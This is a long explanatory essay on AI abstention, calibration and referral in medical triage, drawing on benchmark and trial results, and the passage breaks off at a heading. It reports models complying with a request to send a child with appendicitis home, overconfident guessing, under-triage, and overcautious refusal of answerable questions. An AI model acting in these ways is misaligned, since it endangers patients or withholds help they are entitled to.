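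Yang and Wu also tested Qwen's questions by comparing, in 105 cases, the question it chose with one picked at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68 percent of the time after its own question and 57 percent after the random one. Those diagnoses were right 65 percent of the time after its own question and 67 percent after the random one. Its questions may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, but there is little sign that they made its diagnoses more accurate. A poison specialist's questions are useful because toxicologists worked out beforehand which answers matter.

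Finally, they gave Qwen the same cases with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It was right in 105 situations, wrong in 32 and abstained in 63. With the third option of asking, it ended up right in 78, wrong in 30 and without a diagnosis in 92. It lost 27 correct diagnoses and avoided only two wrong ones, which would be a worse result overall even if a wrong diagnosis were seven times as bad as a needless referral. When Qwen had all the evidence, the option to ask reduced wrong diagnoses by 14 percentage points, but this was partly because Qwen asked for facts that didn't exist in half of those cases.

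Asking is clearly right in many cases, but adding it to a list of options doesn't teach a model when to ask.

### Exams with the right answer removed

In most tests of abstention, the model can't ask questions. Researchers remove the right answer from a multiple-choice medical exam question and count how often the model picks a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) tested models on a benchmark called MedQAbstain, which added an "I abstain" option and presented abstaining as a safety-critical decision with consequences for patients. Leading models rarely chose it, even when they couldn't see the question.

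*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions in which "None of the Above" replaced the right answer. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-4o chose that option about 30 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50 percent. Otherwise, they chose a wrong treatment or test. Larger models were better at finding the right answer when it was listed, but their ability to reject a list of wrong answers didn't improve as much. Guo and colleagues call the gap between these two abilities the "humility deficit".

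In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues studied what makes models abstain. They prepared four versions of each exam question: the original, one with an option to abstain, one with key facts removed, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by how many answers a model would have to list to be 90 percent sure of including the right one. Adding the option to abstain usually raised both uncertainty and abstention, while removing the facts had much less effect. Using larger models, worked examples or step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

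This is useful for designers, who can easily give an assistant an explicit way to pass a case on. It is also worrying, because the missing facts should have mattered more than the list of options. A poison specialist who hasn't been told the dose should hesitate even if the form has no box for "unsure".

Models also abstain too little on questions that have a right answer. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) gave models six sets of medical questions. Qwen3.8-27B got about 27 percent of them wrong when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on only 2.3 percent, and its accuracy on the rest was about one percentage point higher. Most of the other general models tested abstained on 5 percent or less.

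Newer models have this problem to different degrees. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) mixes together the answer options of several questions and removes some of the right ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the fewest false answers on every benchmark, but it still answered 17 percent of the unanswerable questions on a set of stories and articles and 54 percent on a set of medical questions with images.

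### Whether these exams measure caution

A medical student who knows how to treat a heart attack may well tick the closest option on an exam when none is right, because exams nearly always include a right answer. That choice is weak evidence of what the student would do for a patient. Perhaps the models are doing the same thing, and the tests measure how closely they follow the exam format rather than their clinical caution.

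This objection has a lot of merit. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which removes the right answers from multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, notes that the questions themselves can still be answered. Only the correct option is missing, and the model may know the answer. The model may also have trouble working out what abstaining means. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses two instructions, one to abstain if unsure and the other to abstain if none of the choices is correct. A model that is certain every choice is wrong should abstain under the second instruction but has no clear reason to do so under the first.

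The wording of the option to abstain also affects how often models choose it. Guo and colleagues kept the patients and the wrong answers the same but changed "None of the Above" to "I don't know", and GPT-5.2's abstention rate on the difficult cases fell from just over 50 percent to 25 percent. With "I need assistance" it fell to 20 percent. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise found that abstention varied substantially with the wording of the prompt when models had to rate a patient's pain from a transcript that contained no information about it.

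The best way to test the objection is to take away the list of options. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave the same five models both kinds of test in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. Premature closure is a doctor's error of settling on a diagnosis without enough information. The table shows how often, in percent, each model committed to an answer when it shouldn't have. The second figure in each cell is the rate after the researchers told the model to abstain, ask, escalate or refuse where appropriate.

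| Model | Exam questions with the answer removed | Open-ended health questions | Queries designed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 / 42 | 21 / 16 | 74 / 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 / 65 | 25 / 19 | 59 / 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 / 29 | 24 / 16 | 90 / 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 / 48 | 34 / 28 | 77 / 62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 / 53 | 45 / 38 | 91 / 82 |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the misleading queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions but was second worst on the open-ended ones. A hospital that used the exam questions to choose the most cautious model could therefore choose the wrong one.

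The problem persists when questions have no answer options. Some of the open-ended questions left out important facts without mentioning anything alarming, and the models answered between 73 and 96 percent of these too readily. In one, a patient described recurring hand tremors with almost no context, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice before it recommended seeing a doctor. When facts were missing but the case sounded urgent, the models answered too readily only 5 to 36 percent of the time. They responded to signs of danger much more reliably than to missing information. This is a serious weakness in a first tier, because a dangerous case can sound harmless until someone asks the right question.

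One of the misleading queries described a five-year-old with fever, nausea and clear signs of appendicitis, and told the model to write notes for sending the child home with antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but the other four models went along with the plan, two of them despite pointing out the risk. Their compliance cannot be explained by a missing option.

Open-ended tests also have a weakness, because a judge has to decide whether a reply was too confident. Handler and colleagues mostly used language models as judges. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that the choice of judge changes how safe a model appears. Some patients with a tremor would surely prefer a list of possible causes to a series of questions.

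The exam percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would mislead a patient, as the objection holds. But the objection doesn't show that the models are cautious enough, because they also commit to an answer too early in ordinary conversation. The most useful test for a referral system would remove facts about the patient rather than answers, let the model ask for those facts, and have clinicians judge what it did.

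### Confidence and accuracy in radiology

A first tier that defers when its confidence is low needs to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) tests this with difficult medical images.

The second version of the test covers 200 cases and 16 models, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A model states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 4, and can also reply "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. On this measure, called RadLE-C, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

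Different models came first on two other measures. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, nearly matching the radiologists, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognizing when to pass a case to a human. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered less often. The open-weight and specialized medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

Accuracy has improved quickly. On the first version of RadLE, the best model at launch was right about 30 percent of the time. By November 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro was right 51 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for trainee radiologists and 83 percent for qualified ones, according to Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. A designer choosing a first tier might still reasonably prefer a less accurate model that hands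 over when it should, because the second tier can make up for the first tier's inaccuracy only in the cases it receives.

The scoring isn't ideal for medicine. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at every level of confidence, a model that is 60 percent sure gets the best average score by claiming to be completely sure. The scoring discourages answers that are more likely wrong than right, but a doctor would usually want much better than even odds before acting alone.

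### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess because their training and tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no idea which of four options is right can expect a quarter of a point from guessing and nothing from saying "I don't know". A developer who wants a high score will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

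The remedy they propose is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only if p is greater than 75 percent. A model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is guessing among four options expects to lose 2 points and should abstain. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it worth answering only when the model is more than t sure. This is the referral threshold again, with the cost of a mistake built into the exam.

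Exam scores may be only part of the explanation. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the problem to training on human ratings, which can teach a model to please users by doing what they ask. Handler and colleagues suggest that training data contain more examples of responding to an emergency than of noticing missing information. Neither team tested its explanation, but both explanations fit the finding that models respond better to alarming symptoms than to missing information.

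When a model is asked the same question several times, variation in its answers may reveal uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly while removing more and more of the background information. Their answers varied more as information was removed, as they should, but their stated confidence didn't reliably fall.

### Ways to make models abstain

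The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Handler and colleagues tried a safety prompt that reduced premature closure in all five models and, in four of them, barely affected accuracy on exam questions with a right answer. The exception was Grok 3, which improved most on the unanswerable questions but also got more of the answerable ones wrong or left them unanswered. Even with the prompt, every model committed to an answer too early on more than half of the misleading queries.

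An instruction or example can also make a model abstain on the wrong questions. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) showed 13 models an example of a question that a report couldn't answer. The models then declined 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.75 for the questions they still answered. The example did little to help the models pick out the answers that were likely to be wrong.

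Another approach is to change the rewards in training. A method called TruthRL gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning also helps models abstain when a task leaves out information.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether a model has to learn to abstain at all. Their method is a form of selective prediction, in which a system shows some of a model's answers and withholds those likely to be wrong. It works as follows:

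1. Train the model only to answer correctly, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including a refusal.
2. Have the trained model answer a set of questions with known answers, and record its internal activity each time.
3. Train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether an answer is right.
4. When a new question arrives, let the model answer it, and have the probe score the answer.
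5. Show the answer if its score is above a chosen threshold, and withhold it otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues compared methods while keeping the share of questions answered the same, which matters because any model can make fewer mistakes by answering fewer questions. When the model Qwen3-8B answered 78 percent of one set of trivia questions, 14.2 percent of its answers were wrong with the new method, 15.4 percent with TruthRL, and 18.1 percent with the probe but without the extra training for accuracy.

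Across three models and three sets of questions, the new method had a small advantage over TruthRL: its error rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The more important difference for a referral system is that a designer using a probe can change the threshold at any time, whereas retraining the TruthRL models with different rewards for abstaining hardly changed how often they answered. A panel of clinicians could choose a strict threshold for drug doses and a looser one for questions about sunscreen.

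However, the models were small and the questions tested general knowledge. Trivia questions also don't depend on further facts from the user, so these results concern only missing knowledge. In a medical assistant, a low score would mean that the answer was doubtful, but the assistant would still have to decide whether to ask the user for more information or refer the case.

Some of the newest models have the opposite problem and abstain too much. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on satellite images and lets them reply that the evidence is insufficient. On recognition questions that had an answer, GPT-6.1 Sol gave this reply in 30 percent of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 39 percent and GPT-6.1 Terra in 43 percent, mostly without looking at an image. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

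Their caution did improve the remaining answers. On questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 59 percent of attempts and was right in 98 percent of the rest. GPT-6 Sol abstained in only 8 percent and was right in 78 percent of the rest. These questions were about satellite images, and the models might behave differently in medicine, but we can no longer assume that a leading model will always guess. A first-tier model that gives up before looking at the image refers too early, like a poison specialist who pages the toxicologist before asking what the child swallowed.

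### Doctors' confidence and reluctance to call

Doctors aren't especially well calibrated either. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American physicians four written cases. The physicians were right 55 percent of the time on the two easier cases and 6 percent of the time on the two harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. The more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested, so the physicians who most needed a check didn't necessarily seek one.

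The study used written cases, and physicians may be more careful with real patients. The radiologists on RadLE also did better than every model when confidence counted towards the score, although they earned just under half of the available points. No human first tier is perfectly calibrated, so it would be unfair to reject an AI assistant for being imperfectly calibrated. But a specialist in poison information works from written rules and can page a toxicologist, which limits the damage from misplaced confidence.

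Recognizing one's limits is also not enough if calling for help is unpleasant. A trainee may know that a senior doctor would handle a case better and still not call at three in the morning. Tara Kennedy and colleagues observed and interviewed trainee doctors in Canadian teaching hospitals for *Preserving Professional Credibility* (2009). When deciding whether to ask for help, the trainees considered how important the question was and whether it was beyond their role, but also whether the supervisor was available and approachable, and how asking would make them look. They wanted to seem able to work independently, and some worried that asking too often would damage their credibility.

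An AI assistant has no career to protect, yet the models that Guo and colleagues tested chose "I need assistance" even less often than "I don't know". They may have picked up this reluctance from human writing or from training that rewards helpful answers, but nobody has established the cause. Senior hospital staff can make it easier for colleagues to call them by responding kindly, but this presumably won't do much for a language model. A written rule can help both clinicians and models. Under the Oregon Poison Center's guideline, paging the toxicologist at three in the morning is standard procedure, so a specialist can do it without seeming ignorant. An assistant with a similar rule would ask for help even when it wasn't otherwise inclined to.

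## How well AI assistants send people to care

Many people ask a chatbot whether they need to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health every day, and about 70 percent of those conversations happen outside clinic hours, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

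An assistant can fail these people by sending them to less urgent care than they need (under-triage) or more urgent care than they need (over-triage). The same assistant can make both errors with different people.

### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can read a user's medical records. In February Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, published the first independent test of it in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the team wrote 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to settle how urgent each one was. The researchers then ran every scenario under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. They changed the patient's race or gender, added an obstacle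 such as a lack of insurance, or had somebody play down the symptoms.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. It under-triaged 52 percent of the emergencies. It also told about 65 percent of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to an emergency department, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). It did best with the cases in between.

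The AI assistant recognized strokes, severe allergic reactions and meningitis, but had trouble with worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one asthma scenario, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait.

Users who played down their symptoms, or mentioned family or friends who did, were more likely to get less urgent advice, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this shift. If an assistant would otherwise give the less urgent advice to 10 percent of patients, that odds ratio raises the figure to about 57 percent. A relative's opinion is some evidence, because the relative can see the patient, but it is poor evidence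 about blood acidity. Race, gender and access to care had no significant effect.

ChatGPT Health should show a banner with the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline when a user describes thoughts of suicide, but Healthcare Brew reports that the banner appeared in only four of 14 such scenarios. It appeared more reliably for people at lower risk than for people who described how they meant to harm themselves. In *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, emergency medicine resident Kristen Panthagani describes one case in which the banner appeared every time until the researchers added normal laboratory results to the patient's message. ChatGPT Health then replied that the results didn't explain the suicidal thoughts, and the banner disappeared.

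The poison centers' override for self-harm prevents this because a normal test result can't cancel the override. A confidence score would be a poor substitute for that rule. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 answers in which a chatbot under-triaged a psychiatric emergency. The chatbot rated its confidence as high in all 23, so a system that passed on only low-confidence answers would have missed these emergencies. About 96 percent of all the confidence ratings were high.

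### What the 52 percent rests on

OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. Its spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access so far. The objection has some merit, because the test required the chatbot to pick a triage level even if it would normally have asked a question first.

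Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, re-examined the data the Mount Sinai team had released. The emergency department was the only acceptable answer in just four of the 60 scenarios. Two of these described worsening asthma and two described ketoacidosis, each once with test results and once without. Each scenario had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers. The 52 percent comes from the 33 answers that recommended too low a level of care.

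Of those 33 answers, 28 were about asthma and 5 were about ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health therefore sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in 27 of 32 answers, a much better record than the news coverage suggested. The strokes and allergic reactions that it handled well aren't counted in the 52 percent, presumably because the physicians had accepted more than one level of urgency for them.

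Doctors also disagree about the asthma patient. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send that patient to the emergency room. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency room was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the plain versions of the 60 scenarios to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in the style of a patient, and had the models either pick a letter or answer in their own words. Two AI judges assigned each free answer to one of the four levels.

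| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 scenarios | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 79% | 50% |

The medical facts given to the models were the same in every row, but the under-triage rate ranged from 17 to 50 percent. In the bottom row, every answer counted as a miss was at the "24 to 48 hours" level. Most of these answers included advice to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. In 60 percent of all patient-style free answers, the advice depended on information that the model didn't have and the patient would have to check.

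An answer format can create misses or remove them, and free answers do not always look worse than they are. Fraile Navarro and colleagues got the opposite result in an earlier experiment with their own asthma scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could use its own words.

They couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health, so nobody knows how it would have done in a real conversation. But 52 percent is clearly a bad estimate of how often it fails in emergencies generally. The findings about reassuring remarks from relatives and about crisis banners are more reliable, because the effect of the remarks comes from comparing scenarios with the same answer format, and whether the banner appears doesn't depend on which letter the chatbot picks.

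### When people use the models themselves

Letting people talk to a model didn't help in a randomized trial that also appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026, which counts against the idea that ChatGPT Health does badly because it can't hold a conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom for the trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, and decided what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions they had in mind. Three groups talked to an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

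The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times those of the people using AI.

The models alone were right about where to go for care 56 percent of the time. People using them were right in no more than 44 percent of cases, about the same as the control group. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, and talking to a model did not significantly change that.

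Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out facts that the model needed. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean says in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). A poison specialist avoids this problem by asking standard questions.

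The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, but users left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent of the suggestions were right. Users had to pick out the right one, but telling meningitis from a migraine, for example, takes the medical knowledge they needed the chatbot for. Only 39 percent of the conditions they listed were correct, which is hardly better than chance.

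The models were also inconsistent. Two participants used very similar words to describe a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. A model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024 and collected the conversations between August and October of that year. OpenAI told NPR that it has since corrected some of the problems in the version they tested, so we can't tell from the trial how well people would do with a current model. The participants also weren't ill, and somebody with a real headache might describe it better or worse than somebody reading about one.

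Testing a model alone doesn't show how well it will send people to care. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with an AI playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57 percent of the time, close to the models' own score, but their results barely predicted how real people did in the same scenario. High scores on medical exam questions didn't predict people's results either. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80 percent on related exam questions, while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the answer right.

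In one study, newer models usually did not ask for information that users had left out. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a patient's story in stages. At some stages, the right response was to ask for more information before recommending anything. The models did this in 19 percent of their responses, or 33.5 percent after a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment straight away.

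In the paper's example, a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 replied with advice to lie down, lists of reasons to call 911 and common causes, and questions at the end. The information is good, but a dizzy person has to read all of it to reach the questions. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the test cases and classified the answers, and a different judge might have given more credit for a question at the bottom of a long reply. Still, users who first mention only some of their symptoms seem likely to get a recommendation based on only those.

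### Twenty current models and 900 synthetic patients

The most recent comparison, Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (October 2026), involves no users. It tested 20 models on 900 synthetic patients. The model receives a summary of what a patient told a general doctor, with a note that any symptom not listed is absent. It names up to five possible diagnoses and may flag one as a danger. A flag counts as escalation, which means the doctor should go beyond routine care at this visit, for example by ordering a scan or making an urgent referral.

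Of the 900 patients, 640 had something serious and 260 had something benign. These are the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Score | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.2 | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 40.5 | 10.2% | 23.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
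| Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The score uses the 7:1 ratio from the section on thresholds and penalizes escalating a serious case for the wrong reason as much as escalating a case needlessly. It then gives serious and benign cases equal weight, regardless of how many there are of each.

Claude Opus 5.5 received about 19 penalty points per hundred serious cases, about 13 for misses (1.9 × 7) and about 5 for wrong reasons. It received about 28 per hundred benign cases, for an average of about 23. A model that escalated every patient and gave them all the same diagnosis would receive about 87. Opus 5.5 avoided 64 of those 87 points, which gives it a score of 73.5 percent. A perfect model would score 100 percent. Llama's score is negative because it did worse than the model that escalated everyone.

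The data can't separate the top five models, so the small differences between them don't mean much. GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol missed the same share of serious cases, but GPT-6.1 Sol escalated far fewer benign ones. It was therefore better at telling serious cases from benign ones, not just less likely to escalate.

Each model's misses were also concentrated in one or two conditions. All 12 of Opus 5.5's misses were cases of cluster headache or sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Of the 13 serious cases GPT-6.1 Sol missed, 11 were pancreatic cancer. A written rule for the conditions each model tends to miss could therefore prevent many of these misses.

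Cortico also tested whether a reassuring remark would sway the models. It gave seven of them the same patients with one added sentence that named a benign condition as the clinician's working diagnosis. None of the seven showed a reliable change in either direction. That is encouraging after the ChatGPT Health result, but the two tests differ in many ways, and most of the cases here were clear-cut.

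The cases were clear-cut because Cortico's rules excluded about a quarter of the adult cases in the database as too ambiguous to label or likely to be labeled wrongly. In an audit, 27 percent of the models' answers on the excluded cases were unsafe, compared with 15 percent on the included ones. A real first tier can't exclude patients with ambiguous cases, so 1.9 percent probably underestimates how often Opus 5.5 would miss something serious in practice.

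Another reason for caution is that Cortico sells clinical software. It is also quite possible that three of the top four models did well partly because the labels reflect their own judgment. The labels come from written rules that Claude Opus 5.5, which came first, helped to draft. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which came second and fourth, wrote a set of reference answers, and the rules agreed with these in 97 percent of the fresh cases that both had decided. Cortico discloses all this and has asked clinicians to check the ratings, but they haven't finished.

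### What the rates mean for a thousand questions

Nearly three quarters of the patients in MedSafe-Dx had something serious. The proportion is surely much lower among people who ask a chatbot about their health. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 have a serious problem, and an assistant misses 2 percent of those 50 and escalates 28 percent of the other 950.

- Of the 50 people with a serious problem, it refers 49 and misses 1.
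- Of the other 950, it refers 266 and keeps 684.
- It makes 315 referrals in total, and 266 of them, or 84 percent, are needless.

About nine in ten of Opus 5.5's escalations were right on the benchmark's own mix of patients. When the mix includes many more healthy people, about five in six are wrong, even though the error rates are nearly the same.

The referrals are still useful. A person the assistant refers has about a 16 percent chance of a serious problem, up from 5 percent before asking, while a person it doesn't refer has a chance of about one in 685. If those rates held up, not being referred would be good reassurance for most families. But whoever receives the referrals has to see more than six people for each one who needed to come.

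The mix of serious and benign cases also changes which model is best. Claude Haiku 4.5 came 18th out of 20 because it missed 15 percent of serious cases, but it escalated only 17 percent of benign ones. Among the same 1,000 people, it would miss between seven and eight serious cases and refer about 161 people needlessly. If a miss is 7 times as bad as a needless referral, Haiku's weighted error total is about 213, which is better than the 273 for the assistant above.

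Haiku ranks above the more cautious model only if a miss is less than about 16 times as bad as a needless referral. Missing a heart attack or liver failure is clearly worse than that, and most people would rightly prefer the more cautious model. But the ranking depends on a judgment about how bad each error is and a guess about who is asking, neither of which comes from the benchmark.

The figures in real use could be better or worse than these. The needless escalations in MedSafe-Dx were concentrated among patients with swollen limbs or bronchitis, and a public chatbot probably gets more questions about sore throats. But it also gets the ambiguous cases that Cortico set aside, and its users don't supply a complete list of symptoms.

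### Advice to see a doctor in nearly every answer

Real chatbots often refer almost everyone, whereas the assistant in the thousand-question example keeps two thirds of people at home. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 the same 227 questions in July 2025. Patients had sent these questions to online doctors, and a doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of them as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent advised the patient to consult a medical professional, at least if the symptoms got worse.

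Such advice has the same weakness as a disclaimer on every reply, because it barely helps patients judge how urgent their problem is. About 18 percent of the questions were highly urgent. Even if all of those patients were among the 97 percent told to consult a professional, a patient given that advice would still have only about an 18 percent chance of having a highly urgent question.

The wording of the advice was more useful than the bare advice. Reis and colleagues graded each answer on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to an instruction to seek help urgently. All four models used stronger wording for more urgent questions. Low-urgency questions made up a third of the total but received only 15 of the 213 instructions to seek help urgently. Only four of the 135 answers with nothing stronger than "see a doctor if it gets worse" went to patients with a highly urgent problem. Someone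 who could compare many answers would learn to tell a real warning from a routine one.

Most users see only one answer, though, and may well not know that nearly everybody is told "you should make an appointment." The models also didn't use their strongest wording consistently. GPT-4o told patients to seek help urgently in only 23 answers, two of them to low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of the 40 highly urgent questions got weaker advice.

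Those patients were still told to see a doctor, and some may not have needed to hurry. Reis and colleagues didn't check whether the medical advice was right, and they used GPT-4o to grade the answers, including its own. Its grades agreed only moderately well with two doctors' grades, so the figures for each level of wording are rough, but only a very large grading error would change the 97 percent much.

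### Whether to go, and how soon

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of emergencies in one test, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9 percent of serious cases in another, MedSafe-Dx. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, but most of the gap probably comes from the tests' different definitions of a miss. In the ChatGPT Health test, telling an emergency patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours counted as under-triage. MedSafe-Dx does not score how soon the patient should be seen, so a cancer referral within two weeks and a same-day airway check both count as escalation. Many of the answers that ChatGPT Health got wrong might well have passed MedSafe-Dx.

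There is fairly good evidence that current models rarely overlook a serious problem, at least in clear-cut cases where they have all the facts. The evidence that they correctly judge how soon someone needs care is much weaker. This matters because "see your doctor this week" would be a disastrous answer for a child who has taken a dangerous dose of acetaminophen.

Over-triage appeared in all three tests of models working alone, regardless of which models the researchers used or how they asked. The models mostly recommended unnecessary routine appointments and medical tests, and much less often needless trips to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health sent no mild cases to the emergency department, but in the test by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recommended urgent care in 18 percent of the situations that didn't call for it.

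The same habit can make an assistant too cautious with mild cases and not cautious enough with emergencies. If it tells nearly everyone to see a doctor fairly soon, it will send people with colds to appointments they don't need and give too little urgency to someone whose asthma is getting worse. Making it more cautious across the board would help the person with asthma but send even more people with colds to the doctor. When Hua and colleagues added their instruction to be safe, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend professional care for 5.5 percent of the patients who needed it, down from 23 percent, but it recommended such care in 57 percent of the cases where it shouldn't have, up from 43 percent.

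To reduce both kinds of error, an assistant must tell the cases apart better, which requires enough information about the patient. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that ChatGPT Health's advice was more accurate when the scenario included vital signs or laboratory results. In the test by Hua and colleagues, the models with the short instruction chose the right action 58 percent of the time across all stages of the patients' stories, and 74 percent of the time at the last stage, when they had all the information the patient would give. Part of that gain came from the mix of cases rather than the added information, because the last stages had fewer cases in which the right action was to ask a question.

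The Oxford trial suggests that this will be harder than it looks, because the user has the facts but doesn't know which ones matter. It is also the only one of these studies to measure what people decided to do after reading the advice. An assistant could ask every question on the poison specialist's list, reach the right answer and convey the right urgency, and the user might still decide to lie down in a dark room instead of seeking care.

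## Handing the case over

A toxicologist paged about a case didn't hear the parent hesitate over the label, and an emergency nurse hasn't read the patient's conversation with a chatbot. They know only what the first tier passes on and what they can find out themselves. A referral can therefore be the right decision and still go badly because important information was lost in the handoff, the transfer of the case and the responsibility for it.

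### What a request for help should contain

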